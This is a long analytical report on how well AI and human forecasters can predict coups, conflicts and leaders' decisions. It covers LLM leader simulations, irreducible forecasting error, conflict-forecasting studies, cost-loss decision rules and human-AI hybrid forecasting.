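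Solopova and colleagues compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four crisis simulations. These were about the Middle East, the Arctic, a wildfire in the United States, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from lists of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

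The second-round figures are about what random guessing would produce, since a guess from three to six options is right 17% to 33% of the time. Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing complexity of the crises, but there are at least two simpler explanations. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The students also discussed the first-round results before making their next choices. According to the published prompt, the models had to answer for both rounds at once, so they probably didn't know what the other players had done.

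The comparison did not directly test forecasting, because the models were prompted to make decisions for each country, not to predict the students' choices, and the students were not leaders. The justifications from all six models mainly cited stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation, and were rarely openly adversarial. This would be a serious weakness in a model meant to imitate a ruler who thinks mostly about power.

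### The model's preferences or the leader's?

If an analyst asks a model what a president should do, the answer reflects the model's own policy preferences, which differ considerably between models. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the American think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested several models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios with two or three options each. When the choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Both models are old, but the gap between them illustrates why the rate at which a model chooses force should not be read as the probability that a real government would use it.

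A model told to play the president still has its own tendencies. Lamparth and colleagues ran their war game with and without the president's instructions, which were to protect American troops, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Including the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, but not GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An analyst who had used only one of the three models could have mistaken its tendencies for evidence of how the president would act.

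A clearer question would be how likely the president is to order an attack by a given date. An analyst can score the answer as a forecast. AI forecasters that now roughly match the best humans on general questions work this way, and they can use base rates, news and other people's forecasts without simulating anyone. A simulated leader might still help such a system by suggesting considerations it would otherwise miss, but nobody seems to have tested whether adding one improves the system's scores.

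### Possibilities and probabilities

Suppose an analyst runs a leader simulation 100 times and the virtual president declares martial law in 40 of them. The 40% measures how often this model produces that outcome with this prompt, not the risk that the real president will declare martial law. Another model or a different wording of the prompt might give 5% or 80%.

To turn the runs into a probability, the analyst would need to know how the simulation behaves before real decisions. Suppose that virtual presidents declare martial law in 40% of runs when the real president is about to do so, and in 30% when the real president is not. If the risk was 2% to begin with, a single run that ends in martial law raises it to

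0.02 × 0.4 / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 2.6%

If the two rates were equal, the run would not change the estimate. Nobody has published these rates for any leader simulation, and estimating them would require many past decisions that are not covered in the model's training data.

The case for using simulations to identify possible outcomes is stronger. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and the International Institute of Forecasters. People using unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while role-playing suggested 42%. Cancellation was still not the most likely outcome, but 42% was high enough to justify precautions, and the parties did cancel. Green describes how managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how their competitors would behave in a new market. The result contradicted the managers'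 expectations so strongly that they ignored it, but it turned out to be right. Advocates of role-playing chose both examples, but in each case the exercise pointed to an outcome that people had underrated.

Language models need far less time and labor for this purpose than human role-players. If an unusual decision appears in 5% of runs, 45 runs give a 90% chance of seeing it. Green's first experiments used about six people per role-play, so 45 role-plays would need about 270 volunteers, while a language model could probably finish 45 in an afternoon. But more runs don't help if the model never produces the decision, and the cooperative bias that Solopova and colleagues found makes this most likely for violent or reckless choices. An analyst can reduce the problem by using several different models and asking for decisions that would shock the leader's advisers.

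Even a good list of possibilities can mislead its readers. Armstrong expected decision-makers to find role-playing compelling because it gives them a vivid, detailed prediction. This helps when the prediction is right, but a chatbot playing the president may explain a decision to declare martial law just as compellingly when the real president has no such plan. Analysts can reduce this danger by estimating the probability of martial law before talking to the chatbot, and raising it afterwards only if the conversation has pointed to a fact or motive they can check elsewhere.

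## How much of the remaining error can be removed?

Better methods and better information remove different parts of a forecast's error. A better algorithm can correct for giving too much weight to infant mortality, but detecting a plot that nobody has reported takes new information, such as a tip from an informant in the barracks. How much AI can still improve political forecasts depends on how much of the error each part accounts for.

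### The floor under a forecast

Suppose p is the probability that a forecaster states, and p\* is the true chance of the event given the available information. With chance p\* the event happens and the forecast scores (1 − p)². Otherwise it scores p². The expected Brier score is therefore

p\*(1 − p)² + (1 − p\*)p² = p\*(1 − p\*) + (p − p\*)²

If the true chance is 10% and the forecaster says 30%, the expected score is 0.13. Of this, 0.09 would remain even if the forecaster had said 10%, and the other 0.04 comes from misjudging the chance. Over many forecasts,

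expected Brier score = average of p\*(1 − p\*) + average of (p − p\*)²

The first average is the irreducible error. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version of this formula that also covers outcomes such as school grades. It calls the second average learning error. Training, teamwork and better algorithms can reduce only the learning error.

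Now take ten countries that each have a 10% risk of a coup attempt, given everything the public knows. The best possible forecast is 10% for each, with an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An intelligence service with contacts in all ten armies might know more. Suppose its information puts one country at 82% and the other nine at 2%. The average risk is still 10%, but the floor is now

(0.82 × 0.18 + 9 × 0.02 × 0.98) / 10 ≈ 0.032

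Talking to the right officers removes nearly two-thirds of the error that no outsider could have removed. Error is therefore irreducible only with respect to particular information, and a claim that coups are unpredictable is incomplete without a description of the forecaster's sources.

A high floor of irreducible error can also make a perfect model look poor. In an earlier example, 100 country-years had a true risk of 20% and another 900 had a risk of 2%. A model that assigns exactly these risks has no learning error, yet its AUC-ROC is only 0.72. Its expected Brier score is 0.0336, against 0.0366 for assigning every country-year the average risk of 3.8%. We therefore can't tell from the modest scores of the published coup models how much better a model could do.

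Nobody can observe p\* for a real country, because each month happens only once. Researchers have tried to estimate the lowest achievable error indirectly, by simulating a system whose rules they know or by giving many teams the same forecasting problem.

### Tweets and perfect knowledge

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times Twitter users would share a link, using only information available before the first tweet. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 and tested their models on the last week. They measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than always predicting the average outcome and 1 for a perfect one. In the example of the ten countries, the highest possible R² is 0 with public information and 0.64 with the intelligence service's information.

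The content of a link barely helped, with R² well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. The best model reached 0.48, but a model that used only the user's past success did almost as well. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining error is chance, because adding more facts improved the forecasts so little.

To test this, they built an artificial network of 7 million users and set how contagious each item was. They could then release the same item from the same user 1,000 times and see how much the result varied, which nobody can do with a real coup. If all items were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of up to 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from item to item, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact figure for each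 item. This is probably because the more contagious items sometimes spread very widely and sometimes don't.

Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are close to the accuracy they achieved. Their simulation is better evidence that a limit exists than of where it lies. It greatly simplifies how people share things, as they acknowledge, and a different amount of variation between items would have given a different limit.

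They also excluded a method they call peeking, in which a forecaster watches how a tweet does at first and then predicts its final reach. Peeking works much better than forecasting from the starting conditions. Political forecasters may want to use it, since a warning that comes after soldiers have joined a protest but before they seize power is still useful.

### What 160 teams couldn't predict about families

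*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams worked on the same forecasting problem with the same data. The data contained 12,942 variables about 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

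The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable model did only slightly worse than the winning models. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. For events such as evictions, the errors were large for families in which the event occurred and small for the others, and coup models likewise make large errors where coups occur and small ones elsewhere.

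The teams may not have reached the lowest possible error. They all learned from the same few thousand families, so they could have shared the same learning error. Lundberg and colleagues therefore interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. The main interviewer for each family did not know the child's grades.

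The interviews suggested several reasons for the errors. Some important events happened after the data ended. One girl began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games, and his average grade was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. The survey also left out some things, such as the elderly neighbour who got another girl ready for school every morning, and measured others too coarsely. A girl whose mother fought with her and sometimes threw her out could only tick "not very close", the same answer available to someone whose mother was merely distant.

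Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. They also could not say how much of the error was irreducible with the questions already asked, and the families were explaining events that had already happened. But their framework shows that the effect of more data depends on the kind of data. Studying more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, but could increase learning error, because a model with more variables needs more cases to learn from.

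Coup forecasters are in a worse position. The Duke project had about 200 possible predictors and 45 events. A model that included every predictor and every pair of predictors would have 20,100 effects to estimate, or about 447 for each event. No method can learn much about unusual combinations of causes from so few events.

### From families to rulers

The figures from these studies don't apply to politics. An R² of 0.48 for tweets can't be used to estimate the best possible score for coups, which are rarer and have different causes. Even a perfect model can have a low R² when events are rare, and in the example with 1,000 country-years it is 0.08.

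The reasons for the errors apply better to politics. A president's heart attack, like the father's death, can't be recorded in data collected before it happens. Friendships between officers, like the helpful neighbour, could be recorded but are missing from the datasets. A yearly score for regime type can leave out as much as the answer "not very close". Measurement may be worse in politics. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) reports that one major dataset counted 6,739 civilians killed in Mexico in 2021 and another counted 28, because only the first included killings by unnamed armed groups. The software that compiled a third dataset from news reports misread a story about a hippo attack at Victoria Falls and entered it as a clash between Zimbabwe and the United States.

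Rulers have more reason than these families to hide their plans, but they may be easier to predict in other ways. Intelligence agencies may intercept rulers' phone calls, while the teams had no such data on the teenagers and had to predict six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect better results over very short periods, such as a day, and where an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the next one. Whether a war is going on now is a good guide to whether it will continue next month, but past values are little help in forecasting a country's first coup attempt in 15 years.

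Even a short-range forecast can have a lot of error that can't be removed if the outcome depends on small details. *As good as it gets?* points out that chaos makes it virtually impossible to predict the weather more than two weeks ahead. Weather forecasters face this limit even though they know the physical laws and measure the atmosphere all day. Political forecasters have no comparable laws, and they may most need to measure something as small as one colonel's mood.

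### Recent violence or a long list of causes?

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have argued for at least a decade about how far their errors can be reduced. In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) compared political violence with other things people try to predict, such as earthquakes. They described real progress but doubted that large amounts of data could produce precise forecasts of rare outbreaks without good theory. In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) asked whether the errors came from poor models and data, in which case forecasts should gradually improve, or whether parts of conflict would always be unpredictable.

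In another study, summarised by Murphy and colleagues, Chadefaux used government bond yields to infer how much danger investors saw before wars, and found that they widely underestimated the risk. The floor could explain why investors were surprised by some wars, but consistent underestimation is a mistake about the probabilities themselves, which better forecasters could in principle correct. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Gartzke's argument, that nobody can know more than the bargaining process already reflects.

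A model's low score is harder to interpret. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, found that their best model of conflict between states used only patterns in past conflicts. Adding other proposed causes usually made the forecasts worse. Even the best models scored only slightly over 7% on precision and recall. The researchers offered two explanations, which the score alone can't distinguish: either the data contain so much noise that 7% is close to the limit, or the field has overlooked a major cause of war.

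Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, make the best-known recent case for simple models. They forecast the number of deaths from conflict one month ahead in about 50 countries between 2018 and 2024. A model that used only deaths in earlier months had an average error of 0.572 on a logarithmic scale. Adding structural variables (income, population, regime type and ethnic divisions) only reduced the error to 0.571. A model without the monthly history had an error of 0.742, but this overstates how well the structural variables predict on their own, because the model still included total deaths in the previous year.

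Their explanation is that violence provokes more violence within weeks, through revenge, repression and new offensives, while income and regime type hardly change. They illustrate it with a simple equation,

y(t) = ρ·y(t − 1) + ε

where y(t) is violence this month, measured from its long-run average, ρ is the share that carries over from last month, and ε is a random shock. The highest possible R² for a forecast h months ahead is then ρ²ʰ. If 80% carries over, this is 0.64 for one month, 0.26 for three months and 0.07 for six. A variable that only tracks a country's long-run average can't raise this limit, however important it is as a cause.

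Two other papers support part of this. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) describes a much more elaborate model that also gives little weight to population and economic activity once it accounts for recent violence. *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity* (2026) reports that a simple linear model captures much of the month-to-month pattern in conflict events in the Middle East.

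Complex models may still be useful. Chadefaux and Schincariol tested whether adding four slow-moving variables improves forecasts based on recent violence, using the same algorithm each time. They did not test their simple model against the most sophisticated systems. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports on a contest to forecast, in advance, changes in deaths between October 2020 and March 2021. Complex models with hundreds of parameters were perhaps the best individual tools, and a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. The organisers still expected a limit to accuracy because they consider conflict inherently uncertain.

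The findings are compatible if complex models gain mostly from detailed or fast-moving data. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi and colleagues, 2022) studied Colombia and Indonesia, which have unusually rich local data. Detailed histories of different kinds of violence gave the best forecasts, and social and economic data were a good substitute. The models reliably identified places with lasting violence but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

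New outbreaks of conflict are the better comparison for coups. Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of deaths, and they warn that their result may not hold where conflict is starting for the first time. A model based only on past coups would have had little basis for forecasting the one in Madagascar in October 2025, since the country's last successful coup had been in 2009. Mueller and Rauh are more optimistic about such cases. They found that topics extracted from 3.8 million newspaper articles help to forecast outbreaks in countries without recent conflict.

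Forecasters also need to tell real outbreaks from near misses. *The Straw that Broke the Camel's Back* (Wannefors, Frank and Schincariol, 2026) argues that the field has overlooked this problem. A country with angry soldiers and crowds in the streets may look the same whether or not a coup follows. New data will reduce the remaining error if the difference lies in something reporters could find out, but not if the officers haven't made up their minds.

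*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, compared forecasts that researchers had made in 2011 with actual conflicts up to 2018. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, especially for major conflicts, but missed some broad regional shifts. Those shifts may have been unforeseeable in 2011, or a better model might have caught them.

### Stating the uncertainty

Some researchers have responded to these limits by using models to estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. A forecast of ten deaths could mean that ten is very likely, or that there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of a hundred. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, describes a contest in which teams had to forecast the number of deaths and how uncertain that number was.

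One of the entries, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 map squares. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of them had any deaths from the fighting. For each square, the system first estimates the chance of any deaths, then the probabilities of different death tolls. Its forecasts, made up to a year ahead, consistently beat benchmarks based on each place's conflict history. The differences in score looked tiny because nearly every square was peaceful, but an experiment with simulated data suggested that they reflected sizable improvements.

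Even a good probability distribution doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from missing information. Mittermaier and colleagues note that some of the apparent randomness in conflict may come from missing data, for example about the motives of key actors, but they don't try to separate this from real chance.

The problem is more obvious for a coup, which either happens or doesn't. A forecast of 10% describes the whole distribution, but it doesn't show whether better information would probably leave the figure near 10% or move it to 2% or 82%, as in the example of the ten countries. A forecaster who can tell which is more likely should report that alongside the probability.

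### What an assassin's aim can change

Accidents cause some forecasting errors that almost nobody could remove in advance. On 8 November 1939, Hitler left a beer hall in Munich 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. After their study of natural deaths, Jones and Olken used such accidents in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) to find out how much depends on a leader's survival. They collected data on 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader.

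Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from those where nobody does, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. Once an assassin has fired or a bomb has gone off, whether the leader dies can depend on a few centimetres or minutes. They found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an autocrat survived an attempt. They also found some effect on the intensity of small conflicts.

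This is good evidence that near-random events can change a country's history, but a single accident may explain little of a forecaster's error. Suppose that 20% of attempts on autocrats succeed, and that democracy follows 18% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Before an attempt, the best forecast gives a move to democracy a 7.6% chance, with an expected Brier score of 0.0702. Someone who knew whether the attempt would succeed could expect a score of 0.0675, only 4% better, because most of the uncertainty is about what other people would do afterwards.

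The accident matters far more when the question is about the leader. If the assassin has a 20% chance of killing the leader, the best forecast of whether the leader will survive has an expected score of 0.16, and knowing where the bullet will go would reduce this to zero. Accidents also accumulate, so a forecast for the next ten years has to allow for many more unforeseeable illnesses, plane crashes and missed shots than a forecast for next week.

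### Have human forecasters reached the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they argue that such events have a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They say this applies particularly to teams, and especially to people with simple automated tools.

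In terms of the formula, they are claiming that trained people have almost no learning error left. Individuals do seem to have some, in the form of noise, but taking a team's median removes part of it, so the claim is more plausible for teams. Tiwari and colleagues found a small gain from adding language models to existing forecasts. This is weak evidence against the claim because, if the gain was real, those forecasts had not made perfect use of the available information.

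AI could also forecast better than people by reading more, even if it reasons no better. A system that reads election results in Amharic has information that most human forecasters lack, so its minimum error is lower. Whether this would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim depends on what counts as a simple automated tool. If people can have an AI system do their research, they can match its information, and if they can see its forecast, they can copy it. In that case AI alone might never get far ahead of people with AI, whatever the true limit on accuracy is.

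Forecasters who expect AI to go well beyond people point to how fast it has improved. A year before the statistical tie of summer 2026, the bots were about 20 points behind the professionals in Metaculus's team comparison. Using a different Metaculus scale, Astral Codex Ten estimated in mid-2026 that the best AI systems scored about 31 points and the top professionals 36, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would match the professionals around the end of the year and be well ahead by the middle of 2027. Forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious about the near future. They gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, which a bot then won.

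People who think the remaining error can be removed and people who think it can't both expect machines to match the best human forecasters, so a match wouldn't settle the argument. Chess programs were about as good as the best human players only briefly, before becoming much better. A program that forecasts fair coin tosses would also match the best humans, but it would stay level with them permanently.

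The latest Metaculus season is weak evidence of a limit on forecasting accuracy. The bots had been gaining on the professional forecasters by well over a point a month, and at that rate they should have been several points ahead by the summer. Instead the two teams were almost exactly level. But a single season's result is uncertain by several points, and the professionals may have improved by using AI themselves.

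Even a real lead could take a long time to show. Suppose AI made perfect use of the public information and people's forecasts had an average learning error of d. If p\*(1 − p\*) averaged v and people misjudged each question by a similar amount, AI's expected lead would equal twice its standard error after about

n = 16v / d

questions. With v at 0.12 and d at 0.01, that is about 190 questions, or two Metaculus seasons of 99 shared questions each. If d were only 0.002, it would take about 960 questions, or nearly ten seasons. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer within two years, which is reasonable if people still have a lot of learning error. If they have only a little, AI could pass them and the scores would still look like a tie.

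The mix of questions also affects how bots compare with people. Astral Codex Ten guessed in mid-2026 that the best bots were very slightly better than people at finance questions and very slightly worse at everything else. A large AI lead in forecasting share prices would not count against a prediction about geopolitics.

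## What can a decision-maker use these forecasts for?

A very uncertain forecast can still be useful if it improves a decision. Meteorologists judge this with a simple rule for choices such as whether to grit a road that may freeze.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule from two numbers. Protecting against an event costs C, whether or not the event happens. If it happens and nobody has taken precautions, the loss is L. When the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper if

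p > C / L

Suppose a coup would cost an embassy $10 million without a workable evacuation plan, and updating the plan for $50,000 would avoid this loss. The threshold for updating the plan is 50,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.5%. In the first section's example, a flagged country had a 2% chance of a coup attempt in the coming month. The expected loss there is $200,000, so updating the plan is worthwhile. Evacuating the staff immediately would cost $2 million, which raises the threshold to 20%, far above the 2% risk, so it would not be justified.

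The alarm matters in this example because the average monthly risk of 0.26% would not have justified updating the plan. But it changes the decision only for actions that cost between about 0.06% and 2% of the loss. Cheaper actions are worth taking everywhere, because the risk is about 0.06% even in a country without an alarm. More expensive ones aren't worth taking even where there is an alarm.

Richardson found a similar pattern in forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred in about 2% of cases. The forecasts' skill corresponds to an AUC-ROC of about 0.83, close to the scores of the yearly coup models, but they were valuable mainly to users whose precautions cost little compared with the possible loss. Averaged over all cost-to-loss ratios from 0 to 1, they provided only 6% of the value of perfect forecasts.

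The rule is easy to misuse because L has to be the loss that the action would avoid, and an updated plan may avoid much less loss than an evacuation would. If the updated plan saved only $1 million, its threshold would be 5%, and the 2% alarm would no longer justify updating it. Richardson also points out that the rule requires a money value for every outcome and assumes the user cares only about average costs. An ambassador responsible for people's lives may reasonably act at a lower probability.

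How long a precaution lasts also matters. If the updated plan stays useful for a year, the risk to compare with 0.5% is the yearly average of 3.1%, which is far higher. Every embassy facing the same costs should then update its plan, with or without a model, and the forecast only helps decide which embassies go first.

The simple rule also leaves out how hard drastic actions are to undo. A government that keeps its staff in place today can still evacuate them tomorrow if the danger grows, but it can't easily reverse a decision to cut off aid or back a rival general, and such a step could provoke the coup. A weak forecast can therefore justify a lot of cheap preparation, but seldom anything expensive or irreversible.

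### Which uses does the evidence support?

The evidence best supports using these forecasts to rank countries for attention. The yearly models place a country that will have a coup attempt above one that won't about four times in five, which is good enough to help decide which country gets another analyst. But the ranking should also account for what is at stake. A 0.5% risk of losing $100 million deserves more attention than a 2% risk of losing $10 million.

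Updating forecasts as news arrives also looks promising. In Madagascar, most of the useful information came in the last two and a half weeks, too late for a yearly ranking. An AI forecaster could reread the news from 161 countries every morning, which few teams of analysts could do. However, there is less evidence that language models update well. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, a 2025 paper, found no measurable gain from giving models the current human forecast along with the news. One of those models had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so current systems may do much better.

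De Neufville argues that decision-makers find a single probability hard to use, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. Conditional questions can help. Embassy staff might ask how likely a coup attempt is within a month if the president dismisses the head of the guard, and how likely it is if he doesn't.

Conditional forecasts, such as the risk of a coup if an embassy evacuates, are easy to misread as claims about cause. If embassies usually evacuate when a coup is close, that risk will be high even though evacuations don't cause coups. Forecasters also can't score a conditional forecast when the condition never occurs. There seem to be no published scores for AI forecasters on conditional questions about coups, so for now these forecasts are more useful for finding out what to watch than for choosing a policy.

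Leader chatbots can similarly suggest moves that an analyst has overlooked, but they have no public record of predicting which move a leader will make. The evidence is weakest for forecasts of the exact day of an event. Polymarket's forecast stood at 17% on the day of the attack on Iran, so an embassy that relied on it and withdrew staff only at 20% or above would have kept them in place.

### Do people forecast better with AI?

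In most governments an official will read the AI's forecast and then make a judgement, so their combined accuracy matters more than the AI's alone. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. For some, the model was told to reason like a superforecaster, and for others it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

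Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Without one unusual question that strongly affected the results, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. It is odd that deliberately bad advice helped so much, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the trial can't show why. People may have ignored the bad numbers and used the assistant for facts and arguments.

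That trial used models that are now old and did not compare people using AI with the AI alone. The second comparison has become more important as AI forecasters have improved. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made it in a small pilot with 77 people, who worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts on live Polymarket questions. Ming sorted those with AI into three groups according to how they had used it:

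| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, barely better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who used AI to check their guesses would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Ming, however, concentrates on the nine people who beat the models.

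The differences between the three groups may not be reliable. Ming sorted people after observing how they worked, and teammates answered the same questions, so nine people could represent as few as three teams. The questions were also live on Polymarket, where anyone who copied the price could have matched the best group. Ming calls the study preliminary and is preparing a larger one. Until that is finished, an agency should test whether its own analysts improve on the AI's forecasts rather than assume that they do.

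### Too much trust and too little

Part of the difficulty is that people are bad at telling when the machine is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI correctly contradicted someone's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People mostly kept their first answer in both cases, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they ignored much of the good advice.

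Berger and colleagues recommend collecting the human and AI answers separately and, when they differ, asking a second person to decide. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and accepted the AI's wrong answers more often than people who had received its advice directly.

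None of those datasets concerned politics. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the same method to geopolitical forecasts, but first turns each probability into a yes or a no. Doing this would be a poor way to forecast coups. With a 50% cutoff, an analyst's 2% and an AI's 40% would both count as "no", and nobody would look into the disagreement. An agency would do better to record both probabilities independently and investigate when they are far apart.

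Other research has found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine and ignore evidence that contradicts it. They may act on its bad advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. Coup forecasting seems especially likely to produce the second error. A system that gives a low probability every month will look right nearly every time, and after a few quiet years officials may stop checking the countries it rates as safe.

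More accurate systems could worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. The paper also reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, tried to identify military targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

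The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways. The cadets were also identifying targets in a survey, which is very different from advising a minister during a crisis.

Teaching officials simply to distrust machines would be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues describe how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that their early experiences with it strongly shape how they use it later. Training on a coup-forecasting system should therefore show officials some of its misses as well as its successes.

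### Taleb and Tetlock on rare, large losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks forecasting tournaments measure the wrong thing. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%. The trader is right to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely, because the market's average move is a loss of 2.3%. A good record on the yes-or-no question "Will the market rise?" would be a poor guide to whether someone could make money.

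The same problem arises when a forecast says how likely a crisis is but not how bad it could be. Suppose two countries each have a 2% chance of a coup that kills at least 1,000 people. Above that level, the chance of exceeding a death toll x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means that extreme outcomes are more common. If α is greater than 1, the average toll among coups that reach the threshold K is

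K × α / (α − 1)

With α at 3, this average is 1,500. With α at 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one of his illustrations, it is about 7,700. The second country's expected losses are about five times as high, but a perfect forecaster would still answer 2% for both. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts α for wars well below 1, where the formula has no finite average. The true average must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than exist, but past wars would give a very poor estimate of it.

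Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts give better answers to questions that would soon be settled, not to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a "yes". Most monthly questions about coups would fall well below this range. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

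Tetlock and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid estimating probabilities. A government can't prepare fully for every frightening possibility, so it has to decide which ones are too unlikely to prepare for. Better forecasters can catch the same share of events with fewer false alarms. In an illustration based on tournament results, ordinary forecasters who want to catch half of all events must accept false alarms in 31% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 16% for superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues leave policymakers to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

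Taleb and colleagues asked sceptically whether moving the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference "in any practical situation". Tetlock and colleagues had used an example more favourable to forecasting, asking what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. The two sides also disagree about whether a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013 called their approaches complementary.

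The cost-loss rule helps settle part of this dispute. A rise in the forecast probability from 15% to 17% changes a decision only if the action costs between 15% and 17% of the loss it avoids, and few actions will fall in that narrow range. A rise from 1% to 10% could change many decisions. Both examples are fair, but neither shows whether forecasts in general are useful.

Taleb's strongest point is about the size of the loss, L. If a coup could cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion, the probability needed to justify a $2 million evacuation could be anywhere from 20% to 0.2%. Correcting a forecast from 2% to 3% would then matter much less than finding out how bad the coup could be. The probability still matters, since a country with half the risk and the same possible losses has half the expected loss. A decision-maker therefore needs to estimate both the probability and the loss, and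 tournament scores are evidence only about the probability estimates.

### What governments do with warnings

Governments have had statistical warnings of instability for decades. The CIA-funded task force behind several models in this report dates from 1994. Thirty years later, Murphy and colleagues reported that the US State Department maintained an Instability Monitoring and Analysis Platform. They recommend using such models mainly to support analysts and draw attention to conflicts that nobody expects.

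Ethiopia shows why the second use could be valuable. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed had made peace with Eritrea and won the Nobel Peace Prize, and many foreign governments believed the danger had passed. In November 2020 he sent troops into the Tigray region, which began an extremely violent war. A model that didn't factor in his reputation might have given a higher estimate of the risk, though Murphy and colleagues don't show that any model did.

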